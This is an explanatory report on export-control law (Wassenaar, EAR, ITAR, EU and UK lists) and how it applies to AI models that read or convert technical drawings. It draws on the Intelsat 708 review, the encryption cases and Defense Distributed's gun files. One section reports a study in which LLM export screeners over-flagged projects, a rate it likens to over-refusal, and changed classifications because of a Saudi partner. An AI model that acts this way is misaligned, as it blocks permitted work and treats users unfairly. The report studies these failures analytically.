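The American definitions of development, production and use come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods. Each member applies the lists through its own law. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) quotes the arrangement's definition of technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". The information can be technical data, such as blueprints, plans and diagrams, or technical assistance, which includes training and advice.

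The EU's controls are based on Regulation 2021/821. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls and those of four other international agreements, and its definition of technology closely follows Wassenaar's. Northern Ireland also applies the EU regulation. The rest of the United Kingdom uses its own version of an older EU regulation, together with British lists of military and other goods. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) combines these in one document, which has no legal force itself.

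All four texts name blueprints, plans, diagrams, and engineering designs and specifications as forms the information can take. They differ around the edges:

| Text | What the information must be necessary for | Wording that differs |
|---|---|---|
| US (EAR) | Development, production, use, or any of the six "use" activities separately | Also names drawings, photographs, design files, speech and visual inspection |
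| Wassenaar | Development, production or use | Information must be "specific"; includes technical assistance |
| EU | Development, production or use | Follows Wassenaar |
| UK military list | Development, production or use | Information must be "specific"; also names algorithms and source code |

The missing words probably matter little for drawings, because the European and British lists of forms are only examples, and an engineering drawing is a plan or a specification even if the text doesn't say "drawing". The word "specific" may matter more, because it lets an exporter argue that a general explanation of how milling machines work does not count as technology.

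The UK list defines "required" in almost the same words as the EAR but gives no worked example. It also applies the definition to military technology, whereas the ITAR use the word without tying it to performance. Under the UK wording, an exporter could argue that a bolt spacing is not "peculiarly responsible" for anything military. The argument might still fail, because many military entries, like the American one for aircraft, have no performance figure.

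The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) contains a General Technology Note much like the American one, but its wording is plainer. Under the EU note, required technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to goods that are not controlled, while the American note refers to products "controlled at a lower level".

Brockmann finds the term "required" hard to apply in practice. He suggests that governments publish guidance on when AI algorithms, training data and models meet the test. He argues that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would not be "required" even for a controlled product that uses them.

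The answer depends on the current list, whatever the wording, and the EU and Wassenaar lists change at different times. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the EU's changes to the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024. They took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Wassenaar published its next list twenty days later, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) attributes that revision to security developments, technological change and market trends.

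The EU also added items in 2025 that the international groups had not agreed on, so an exporter can no longer treat its dual-use list as a late copy of theirs. Britain changes its list about twice a year, and the UK government (2013) makes exporters responsible for checking the latest version. A model that relies on its training data may therefore apply a threshold that officials have since changed. Developers could give it the current lists, but they would still have to decide which country's list should apply to a user whose location the model may not know.

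### Language models as export classifiers

Giving a model the list may not be enough. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (2025), Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 descriptions of 50 British research projects and asked whether each project's owner should apply for export control clearance. A compliance officer at the University of Liverpool supplied the reference answers. The researchers varied the question's wording, then gave the models the UK control list and asked again. They later replaced the open question with a series of yes-or-no steps modelled on the university's procedure.

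The table gives accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's flagged projects that the officer also considered controlled with the share of controlled projects that the model flagged.

| Test | ChatGPT-4o: accuracy / F1 | LLaMA-3.3: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, average | 73.5% / 68.4% | 70.2% / 67.1% |
| With the UK list | 73.0% average / 64.5–75.3% | 71.6% average / 62.9–70.3% |
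| With the expert's yes-or-no steps | 86.0% / 82.4% | 83.7% / 81.1% |

The list made almost no difference to accuracy, though LLaMA-3.3 became less confident in its wrong answers. The expert's steps helped much more. They took the model through the questions a compliance officer would ask, such as whether anything was leaving the country and whether an exemption for public information or basic research applied. Some of the improvement may be specific to these projects, because the expert had reviewed the models' answers about them before the researchers finalized the prompt.

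The scores are less impressive than they look. The final figures are consistent with a set of 43 projects, 16 of them controlled, so the researchers seem to have set aside seven ambiguous cases. A program that always answered "not controlled" would have been right about 63% of the time. When ChatGPT-4o was given only the question, about two in five of the projects it flagged did not need flagging, which would be a high rate of over-refusal in a chatbot.

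Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The test's design is a more lasting limitation, because the models read short prose summaries of research, with no drawings and few of the details that a performance threshold depends on. A closer test of the 400 MHz reasoning would give a model two drawings that differ by one tolerance and ask whether the difference puts the machine on the control list.

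The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4o to reconsider 11 of its wrong answers, and it corrected four. LLaMA-3.3 corrected none of its own 11. The prompt told the models to look for mistakes, and the researchers used it only where they already knew the answer was wrong. A deployed model wouldn't have that help, and it might also change correct answers to wrong ones.

ChatGPT-4o reported average confidence of 82% to 92% on ambiguous cases. The paper treats this steadiness as a sign of good calibration, but a well-calibrated model should report lower confidence when an expert can't settle the answer. High confidence would be a particular problem if a developer planned to send only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer.

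In a last test, the researchers added a foreign university to the partners of a project that both models had classed as not controlled. Both models kept their answer when the university was the University of Amsterdam but changed it when it was King Saud University in Saudi Arabia, although the technical description was the same and Yale was already a partner. The paper calls this bias. A destination can legitimately affect whether an exporter needs a licence, but not whether the technology is on the control list. Some of the models' explanations nevertheless reclassified the technology itself as dual-use.

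## Helping someone with their own data: the Intelsat 708 failure review

Unlike Honeywell and Quadrant, which got into trouble for sending American drawings abroad, the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes got into trouble in 1996 over data that had come from China. Chinese engineers wanted outsiders to check their explanation of why one of their rockets had crashed. A user who uploads his own diagram and asks a model what is wrong with it is making much the same request.

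### The crash and the review

On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket took off from Xichang, in southwestern China, carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by Loral. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the launch tower and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. China reported six deaths, but by other accounts about 100 people died.

China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state-owned company that sold the launch, announced within two weeks that the fault lay in the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers, who had paid almost $500 million in claims for earlier Chinese launch failures, refused to cover new launches until independent experts had reviewed the explanation. China Great Wall asked a Loral vice president to chair the review. He recruited engineers from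 Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics.

The committee met in Palo Alto in late April and in Beijing a week later. The Chinese side supplied the material: about 14 technical reports, design details of the measurement unit, and the telemetry (readings the rocket had radioed to the ground). Some reviewers also saw partly opened measurement units and toured the workshops. The Hughes chief scientist described one afternoon as a "tutorial" in which the Chinese engineers explained their design to the Americans.

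The measurement unit had several frames turned by small motors. The Chinese engineers blamed a wire to the inner frame's motor. The rocket had veered three times, so they thought the wire had repeatedly lost contact and reconnected, but the reviewers were not convinced.

| What the Chinese engineers said | How the reviewers responded |
|---|---|
| The wire disconnected and reconnected in each of three cycles. | A single break would be a simpler explanation, and it could be somewhere else. |
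| The flat readings from another frame, the follow-up frame, were bad data. | Explain the flat readings, and confirm that this frame was working. |
| A simulation reproduced the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. | Account for all 22 seconds. |

They also recommended better quality control, tougher environmental tests and backups for any part whose failure alone could destroy the rocket.

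None of these comments contained an American design. China Great Wall had already listed a fault in the follow-up frame among four possible causes in March, and then ruled it out. The reviewers mainly contributed the judgement that it had ruled the fault out too early.

China Great Wall began testing the follow-up frame around 20 May, ten days after it received the committee's report. In September it announced that the fault was in that frame, and it later traced the cause to deteriorated connections inside a power amplifier. The timing suggests that the reviewers helped, though the Chinese engineers might have returned to the frame anyway when they could not reproduce the rest of the flight. One reviewer thought the engineers would have kept their original explanation without the committee.

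### The fax to Beijing

Loral knew from the start that the committee had no export licence. At the first meeting, a Loral manager told the members he thought that without one they could receive information, ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, and discuss anything in the public domain. Loral had recently been more cautious about two other launches, proposing to the State Department on 3 April that its staff would neither comment nor ask questions during any failure analysis.

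The committee's secretary, a Loral engineer, faxed a draft report to China Great Wall on 7 May. Two days later Loral's general counsel, believing the draft had not left the company, sent a copy to outside lawyers. Loral's export control manager later said he told the secretary on 10 May not to release the report without State Department approval. The secretary faxed the final version to China that same day. The following week a Defense Department analyst read about the review in a trade newspaper and called Loral to ask which licence covered it.

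The State Department told both companies to stop and to disclose what they had done. Loral answered in June that its staff had acted in good faith and that harm to US interests "appears to have been minimal". It called the failure to seek approval a serious mistake but did not admit to a violation. Hughes concluded that its employees had made no unauthorized export.

### Disputed harm and two settlements

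US agencies disagreed about the damage. The CIA found that the report disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how, but it had reviewed only the report, and only for the risk of missile proliferation. The Defense Department also read the minutes of the Beijing meeting. It counted 18 violations, saw potential for "moderate harm" to national security, and concluded in 1997 that the companies had performed a defense service without a licence. The State Department thought the information could significantly improve the guidance system's manufacture and reliability.

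In 1998 a team from several agencies reexamined the case. It doubted that China would use this particular guidance system in future intercontinental missiles. It was more worried that the failure reviewers had shown Chinese engineers how Western engineers diagnose a failure, because China could use the same methods on its missiles.

A House select committee, known as the Cox Committee after its chairman, Christopher Cox, took a harsher view. On Intelsat 708, it judged that China could adapt the guidance system for a road-mobile nuclear missile, although the unit would first need strengthening. Loral denied that its participation in the review had led to any of China's improvements to the rocket. China also disputed the committee's account, in a rebuttal reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1999). The committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* also examines Hughes's part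 in investigating two earlier failures, in 1992 and 1995.

Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, agreeing to pay the government $14 million and spend about $6 million on better export controls, according to USINFO's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002). Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges. The Washington Times (2002) reported that Loral could pay the $14 million over seven years without interest and that the Justice Department ended its investigation without prosecuting.

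Hughes had sold its satellite business to Boeing in 2000, so both companies signed the second settlement in March 2003. They agreed to a $32 million penalty to resolve 123 charges, which also covered the 1995 failure and other satellite work, according to SpaceNews. Via Satellite's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003) reports that Hughes would pay $15 million in cash and Boeing $5 million, and that they would spend another $8 million on compliance. The remaining $4 million was a credit for money they had already spent, according to SpaceDaily (2003).

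The Space Review reports that the Commerce Department had examined the analyses of both failures and decided that a 1994 licence allowed the companies to send them to China. That can't be right for Intelsat 708, because no official had seen the report before it reached Beijing. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the review was a defense service.

### Assistance as well as data

The ITAR control help as well as documents. The eCFR's *Defense service* defines the term as "the furnishing of assistance (including training)" to foreign persons with a defense article, at any stage from design and testing to repair, use and destruction. The definition separately covers supplying technical data and training foreign forces. An American engineer may therefore need approval to make a suggestion in conversation, even if she hands over no documents.

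The Chinese origin of the data in the Intelsat case did not matter. When companies asked the State Department to limit the definition to American technical data, it replied in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) that it intended to regulate services "regardless of the origin of the data". In its *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), it similarly asserted jurisdiction over an American who helps fit a commercial part into a foreign-made weapon. A model that followed this rule could not treat a diagram as safe to work on merely because the user had supplied it.

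The ITAR set different rules for different levels of help. According to *22 CFR Part 124*, Lexaris' copy of the rules on assistance, an American company needs no special agreement to train a customer in the basic operation and maintenance of a weapon it lawfully exported to that customer, but it does need one for more advanced maintenance training. A wider exemption for NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden covers repair and overhaul but not changes that improve a weapon's performance.

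That wider exemption allows changes that only make the weapon more reliable. In the Intelsat case, officials complained mainly that the reviewers had made Chinese rockets more reliable. The exemption excludes missile technology, so it would not have covered a rocket even for an ally. But for many other weapons, the same advice can be routine when given to one country and a serious violation when given to another.

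The wider exemption also excludes "manufacturing know-how", the ITAR's term for the detailed processes and techniques that turn a finished design into a working article. Honeywell said it had shared no such expertise when it sent out its prints. The Intelsat reviewers did nearly the opposite, sharing their experience but no prints of their own.

### Help based only on public information

Loral's manager wrongly told the committee that it could freely discuss information in the public domain. The eCFR excludes such information from the controls on technical data, but the rules on assistance require approval for a defense service even when "all the information relied upon" is public.

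State Department officials illustrated the difference with an article from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Anyone may give it to a foreigner without a licence. But an experienced engineer who offers the same article during a technical discussion may be performing a defense service, because choosing it and explaining why it matters conveys some of her expertise. A model does something similar when it selects the relevant paragraph from thousands of public pages and applies it to a user's drawing.

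The State Department has since considered a more permissive rule several times. In 2011 it proposed to control only assistance that used "other than public domain data", according to Steptoe's *DDTC BIS Propose New Rules on Defense Services Cloud Computing*. In 2013 it confirmed that using publicly available information would generally not be a defense service under its revised proposal, but added that people could seldom combine public data and apply them to a weapon without using proprietary information or creating a nonpublic data set. The exclusion also did not cover launch failure analysis, which the proposal listed separately.

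By 2015 the department had replaced this test with one based on the helper's prior knowledge. Repairing or testing a weapon for a foreigner would be a defense service only if the helper already knew American technical data on that weapon or others in the same Munitions List entry. Anyone who had helped develop such a weapon, or had access to its data, would be treated as having that knowledge. The department did not apply this limit to design and development work, because it thought such work inherently advanced another country's military capacity. The test would be hard to apply to a model, because its developer may not know whether the training data included controlled drawings.

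The next proposal, from the State Department (2024), dropped both approaches. It changed "including training" to "including training or consulting" and added separate controls on military and intelligence assistance that involved no weapon. The new controls excluded advice consisting only of general principles taught in schools and universities. The department did not add that exclusion to the main rule on helping with a weapon.

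None of these proposals had changed the basic definition by June 2026, so help based only on public information can still be a defense service. Two provisions, on analyzing launch failures and on helping to fit a spacecraft to its rocket, did survive in another form. The State Department moved them into the Munitions List entries for rockets and spacecraft in 2014. Congress had returned satellite licensing to the department in 1998, after the controversy over the Chinese launches.

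Rule changes in 2025 and 2026 have mostly affected which countries and articles the controls cover. In December 2025 the State Department finalized an exemption in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* for trade with Australia and the United Kingdom. In September 2026 it narrowed the controls on some uncrewed underwater vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring.

A State Department rule published in August 2026, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, classifies repairing ordinary brakes for a foreign owner as a defense service while the brakes are fitted to an aircraft on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls the brakes themselves, but fixing them keeps the aircraft available to its owner. Two users could therefore send a model the same brake diagram, and only the one with a listed aircraft would be asking for help with a defense article.

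The same rule removed some civil aircraft with missile defences from the list. The department reasoned that the equipment was purely protective on these aircraft, and that foreign companies already offered to maintain them. The second reason is close to an argument about uplift, since a ban on American mechanics achieves little if the owner can easily hire others. Servicing the missile defences themselves still needs approval.

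### Technical assistance and the purpose of the help

Wassenaar's international rules for dual-use goods also cover technical assistance, such as instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services. Because such assistance counts as technology, the lists generally control it only if it meets the "required" test. General advice on running a factory would not meet that test, but advice on reaching a controlled tolerance might.

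Article 8 of the EU's dual-use regulation separately controls technical assistance, which the regulation defines as technical support with repair, development, manufacture, testing or maintenance, including help by telephone or electronic means. Anyone providing such help with a listed item needs authorization if officials say the item may be intended for certain uses, chiefly weapons of mass destruction or the armed forces of a country under an arms embargo. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorization.

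Article 8 exempts the transfer of information in the public domain, but the ITAR's rule on defense services does not. Article 8 also exempts the minimum help necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that already has an export licence.

The EAR also have a rule about purpose, section 744.6. US persons need a licence to "support" nuclear explosives, missile, or chemical and biological weapons programmes, with some differences by country. The rule also covers certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. Support includes any service that the person knows may assist one of these programmes, even if the EAR do not control anything she sends. An engineer could breach the rule by advising on an ordinary pump if she knew it was for a nerve agent plant.

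In 2022 Congress widened the Commerce Department's authority to cover help for foreign military, security and intelligence services. The department proposed rules under that authority in July 2024, the same day as the State Department's proposal.

Section 744.6 is in one respect a better guide for a model than the ITAR definition, because it depends on what the helper knows about the purpose and so would not lead a model to refuse every question about pumps. But like *Edler*'s test of intended use, it stops only users who reveal their purpose. The ITAR definition avoids this weakness because it applies to a missile guidance unit regardless of why the engineer thinks the foreigner wants it.

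### Reading a label and finding a fault

When the reviewers questioned the flat readings, the Chinese engineers gained something they would not have gained from having their own labels read back to them. This supports separating two kinds of work among the six diagram tasks: reading out labels, which normally gives the owner of a drawing nothing new, and finding a fault or supplying a missing value.

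Loral's list of permitted activities shows how easily someone can give help while respecting such a distinction. Asking "Why did this signal stay flat?" tells an engineer where to look. Rejecting a conclusion also helps, because an engineer with four possible causes then has only three left to test. A developer that wants its model to decline to diagnose a missile's guidance unit must also keep the model from asking leading questions and from confirming or rejecting the user's theories.

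The amount of explanation also matters. Users usually benefit when a model shows how it found a fault, because they can then find the next one themselves. The 1998 review team was worried about this kind of learning. For a weapon, a full explanation may therefore transfer more know-how than the answer alone, even though it would be the better response to almost any other question.

A serious objection to treating label-reading as harmless is that many people hold drawings they cannot read. The Chinese engineers could read theirs because they had made them. Suppose an armed group captures a missile launcher with a wiring diagram in a foreign language. A model that translates the labels and explains the symbols adds no engineering information to the diagram, but the group may now be able to fire the launcher. Under the ITAR, this could count as assistance in the "operation" or "use" of a defense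 article. The 2024 proposal would have excluded translation from its new controls on military and intelligence assistance, but not from the rule on helping with a weapon.

The objection is right about the launcher, so a developer should not give label-reading a blanket exemption. But refusing all identification would be a mistake. A farmer who photographs a rusty shell in his field also can't tell what it is, and he needs to know to keep away and call the authorities. The model can tell him that without explaining how the fuse works. With the captured launcher, it could name the weapon and warn of the danger but decline to say which connector carries the firing signal.

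## Published files and code: cryptography books and printable gun designs

The ITAR's controls on technical data exclude information in the public domain, so an American can give a foreigner a published missile drawing without a licence, although explaining the drawing may be a defense service. The EAR have a similar exclusion for published information, but the two sets of rules differ on what makes information public and who may make it public.

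### Two tests of what is public

According to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, the channels that count as publication under the ITAR include newsstands, bookstores, open subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Public release in any other form counts only if the responsible government department has approved it first.

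The Commerce Department treats information as published if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The section mentions libraries and conferences only as examples.

| | ITAR: public domain | EAR: published |
|---|---|---|
| Open conference | Counts if it takes place in the United States | Counts anywhere |
| Open website | Not named in the list | Named as an example |
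| Manuscript sent to a journal | Not named in the list | Counts if the author intends it to become public |
| Government approval | Needed for release outside the listed channels | Not needed |

Both exclusions also cover fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells staff that websites without access controls are public domain under the ITAR as well. This reading is broader than the regulation, which doesn't mention websites.

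If an employee of a missile maker posts a drawing of a tail fin on an open forum, thousands of people can download it, but under the State Department's reading it is still technical data because no official approved the release. In June 2015 the department proposed to state explicitly that information is not in the public domain if someone released it without authorization from the department, the Defense Department's security reviewers or another official with the power to approve it. A person who passed the drawing on would break the proposed rule only if they knew that the approval was missing.

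The department presented this as a clarification of what the ITAR already required, but critics saw a new duty to ask permission before publishing. The department has not adopted the wording. The dispute matters to anyone who trains a model on web pages, since a drawing on a forum doesn't show whether an official approved its release. The EAR's test is much easier to apply, because a model with a search tool can check whether a page is open to everyone but has no access to the government's records of approvals.

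### The book and the disk

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Officials did not want foreign governments and armies to have codes that American intelligence could not break. In 1994 a software engineer named Philip Karn asked the department for a ruling on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with the source code of encryption programs printed in its fifth part. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read.

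On 2 March the department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but that this answer did not cover two diskettes available from the book's author, which apparently held the same code. A week later Karn asked about a diskette of his own containing the code from Part Five, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The department ruled that this diskette was a defense article, so Karn needed a licence to mail it abroad, though he could mail the book to anyone there. When he appealed, the Department of State (1994) reaffirmed the ruling.

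Karn sued, arguing that there was no significant functional difference between the book and the disk. In reply, the government cited his own statement that the disk was for people who wanted to build encryption into their applications. Anyone who only wanted to read the code could buy the book.

The judge ruled for the government in March 1996. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code but held that officials were regulating the disk because it made encryption easier for foreigners to use, not because of any idea it expressed. A brief published by the privacy group EPIC objected that Karn needed a licence to publish at all and risked prosecution if he published without one. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, and American courts are especially suspicious of these because they let officials stop speech before anyone has heard it.

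At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so the appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding who was right. James A. Lewis, the Commerce official who then classified Karn's disk, told him that the department's encryption provisions "fully satisfy constitutional requirements".

Events soon supported Karn's point about the book. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the program from it. Working from paper added a lot of tedious work, but the printed code contained all the cryptographic knowledge they needed.

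### Bernstein and Junger

In 1992, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and an academic paper describing it. The department ruled that the program was a defense article even though it was source code rather than a finished product. Bernstein sued so he could publish and discuss it.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled largely in Bernstein's favour in December 1996, just after the President had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Bernstein then challenged the Commerce rules and won again in 1997. Those rules exempted printed source code but not the same code in electronic form, a difference Patel called irrational.

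In 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. They reasoned that source code was a form of expression in cryptography because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and review one another's work, according to Judge Krause's (2026) summary in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later case about gun files. The panel gave no opinion on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs, because it had no evidence that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was essentially a tool for building encryption machines. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened, so the ruling is not binding.

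Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Commerce Department officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared a program to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. A judge could still consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

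By then the government had largely given way. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting people post encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. The department's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), published in the Federal Register, limited the notice requirement to non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. For most encryption, published source code now has the same legal status on a disk as in a book. Published object code also needs no licence if the matching source code meets the same conditions.

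### Printable pistols under the ITAR

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, revived the argument, this time over gun designs. It designed the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer can make at home, and posted the files online in 2013. The State Department wrote to the company that May, telling it to treat the files as technical data and asking it to take them down until officials had ruled on them. Posting the files might have been an unlicensed export because foreigners could download them.

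The company removed the files and waited about two years for rulings. It sued in 2015, a month before the State Department proposed its new wording on the public domain. A federal judge in Texas refused to suspend the controls while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit upheld his decision in 2016, reasoning that the harm to national security from a mistaken release would be permanent.

In June 2018, the State Department reversed its position and settled, agreeing to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its costs. Several states immediately sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement, a few days after the company had begun posting again. In November 2019, the same judge struck down the government's permission because officials had not given Congress the required notice or explained why they no longer thought the files dangerous.

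In January 2020 the administration tried another approach, moving most non-automatic firearms and their technical data from the State Department's Munitions List to Commerce Department control. A second judge in Seattle allowed the transfer for the guns but blocked it for the 3D-printing files. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order in 2021, and the State Department said everyone had to treat the files as ITAR technical data until the decision took effect on 26 May. For more than a year, a pistol could be under Commerce control while the file for printing it remained under State control.

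### The clause for machine-ready files

Under the Commerce Department's ordinary test, posting a file on an open website makes it "published", so after the transfer Defense Distributed could have ended the controls on its own files by uploading them. BIS therefore kept some firearm files under control "when posted on the internet under specified circumstances".

Paragraph (c) of the rule on published information sets out the circumstances. The file must be for producing a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Someone must have posted it online in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code", and it must be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. G-code is the list of movements such a machine follows.

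The table applies the clause to the receiver of an ordinary semi-automatic rifle.

| What someone makes public | Likely status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| A web article on the receiver's history, with photographs | Free |
| A dimensioned drawing, posted as an image | Free |
| A CAD model, posted online | Depends on whether the equipment can take it as it is |
| G-code, posted online | Controlled |
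| The same G-code, printed in a book | Free, because the clause covers only files posted online |

The law thus distinguishes a drawing that a person must interpret from a file that a machine can execute. A skilled machinist could make the receiver from the drawing, but would have to choose the tools, plan the cuts and notice any mistakes. The owner of a computer-controlled mill would need far less skill to load the G-code. As with Karn's book, the printed version is unrestricted even though someone could scan it.

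An AMF file describes an object's shape, and another program normally has to convert that shape into movements for the printer. The clause names AMF anyway, so it evidently allows for some routine conversion by software. Many CAD models need little more conversion than that, so a company that posts one may have trouble telling whether the clause covers the file.

BIS revised its firearms rules again in September 2025 but left the clause unchanged. The clause is narrow and doesn't mention magazines, for example, so a file for printing one can become "published" in the ordinary way.

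### New Jersey and functional code

Export rules could not stop a resident of New Jersey from downloading a gun file from Texas, because nothing would leave the country. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop supplying files to residents. That November, the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The state law is broader than the federal clause because it covers magazines and other components, and applies to files sent privately as well as those posted online.

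During the dispute, the company mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It resumed online distribution in 2020 with screening that excludes people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

The company sued, and the case spent years on whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear it. In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for the state. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code but that judges may not assume it does. Code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose or use, is outside the amendment altogether. To decide whether particular code is expressive, a court should consider:

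- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a machine
- what its purpose is
- what, if anything, it communicates

The company lost because it did not describe its files in enough detail in its complaint for the court to apply this test. It listed the formats and stated that the files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it did not explain which files could program a printer or what any of them communicated. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, and it had declined.

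Commentators read the ruling in almost opposite ways. The title of *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by the gun-control advocates at Everytown Law, suggests a general permission to regulate. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that technology companies now had a better chance of winning protection for their code. Bloomberg's reading is closer to the opinion in one respect. The court did not decide that gun files are purely functional, so a company with a more detailed complaint might still win.

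In August, Defense Distributed filed its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), asking the Supreme Court to take the case. Its free-speech argument starts from the fact that the files do nothing by themselves. A person has to obtain software, a printer and materials, and then use "volition and judgment". The company argues that a file that tells people about an object's shape and construction is information, like a blueprint, however useful it is. It says courts should consider what the file can do only later, when the government tries to justify restricting it. The company argues that courts already do this with threats and incitement, first accepting that the words are speech and then asking whether the state may punish them.

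If a court decides at the outset that a file is not speech, the government never has to show that its law is necessary or that it restricts no more than it should. The company also warns that people with unfamiliar technology would have to explain it in expert detail before a court would consider their rights.

Krause replied that information can be useful without being the kind of communication the First Amendment protects. Krause borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, though nobody would call the robbery speech for that reason. Krause also rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use, while a program can do things that express nothing.

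Another of her comparisons complicates the line between drawings and files. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, like a compass, even though pilots have to read them, and have distinguished them from a book about wild mushrooms, which they treated as ideas and expression. A machinist relies on a production drawing much as a pilot relies on a chart, so by the same reasoning some drawings could lose First Amendment protection too.

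The company also argued that the state law was too vague because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer, and some programmers can use a file that others cannot. The court answered that the law depends on what the file can do, not on the recipient's skill. BIS made a similar choice when it dropped the word "gleaned" from its definition of technology.

A federal court in Florida adopted Krause's test two weeks after the ruling. In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. New Jersey at first declined to respond to the company's petition, but it filed its opposition on 25 November after the justices asked for a response, according to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

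### Model weights and model outputs

An AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably does not cover weights but does cover the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model. Engineers write those algorithms in readable languages and discuss them, as Bernstein did with Snuffle, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one at a time. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it, but the panel left that question open.

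Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a government that licenses them should still build First Amendment protections into the licensing system. That seems prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system years after developers had begun to rely on it.

Mark and Scher think a model's outputs have a stronger claim to protection as speech than its weights. They do not expect courts to treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. But a person can use a model to express something, as he might use any other tool, and other people have a right to receive what it produces. They think the text is still his speech even if he can't fully control the wording.

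This reasoning works well for an explanation of a drawing, which a person will read, but it is less convincing for G-code that goes directly from the model to a milling machine. Under the Third Circuit's test, a court would ask who the recipient was, and here it is the machine. The government might therefore have more freedom to restrict the G-code than the explanation, even if both came from the same conversation about the same part.

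The First Amendment restricts the government but not a private developer's refusal policy, so the developer can have its model decline requests that no law could forbid.

### Explaining a drawing and converting it

The firearm clause leaves a published drawing uncontrolled partly because turning the drawing into a gun takes skill. A capable model can supply some of that skill. If a user uploads a published drawing of a rifle receiver and asks for G-code, the model may turn the drawing into a controlled file in a few minutes. The new file would not be "published" just because the drawing was, since nobody had made the file itself public.

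The developer should therefore consider what the model is about to produce as well as what the user has uploaded. With the receiver, the model could name the part, explain how it holds the bolt and trigger, and discuss why an early design cracked, but decline to write the G-code. It could then still answer most questions from collectors, students and novelists, and it would not need to find out whether a particular drawing was public.

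A model still provides less uplift when the user's source is already public. Defense Distributed's petition mentions millions of downloads, so a model that refused to repeat an existing Liberator file would keep it from very few determined people. The model could provide more uplift by correcting a file that didn't print properly or by adapting the design to a stronger material. An "already public" exception for models should cover the information in the source but not automatically cover new work on it. Even familiar facts may need more care when a model combines them into something new.

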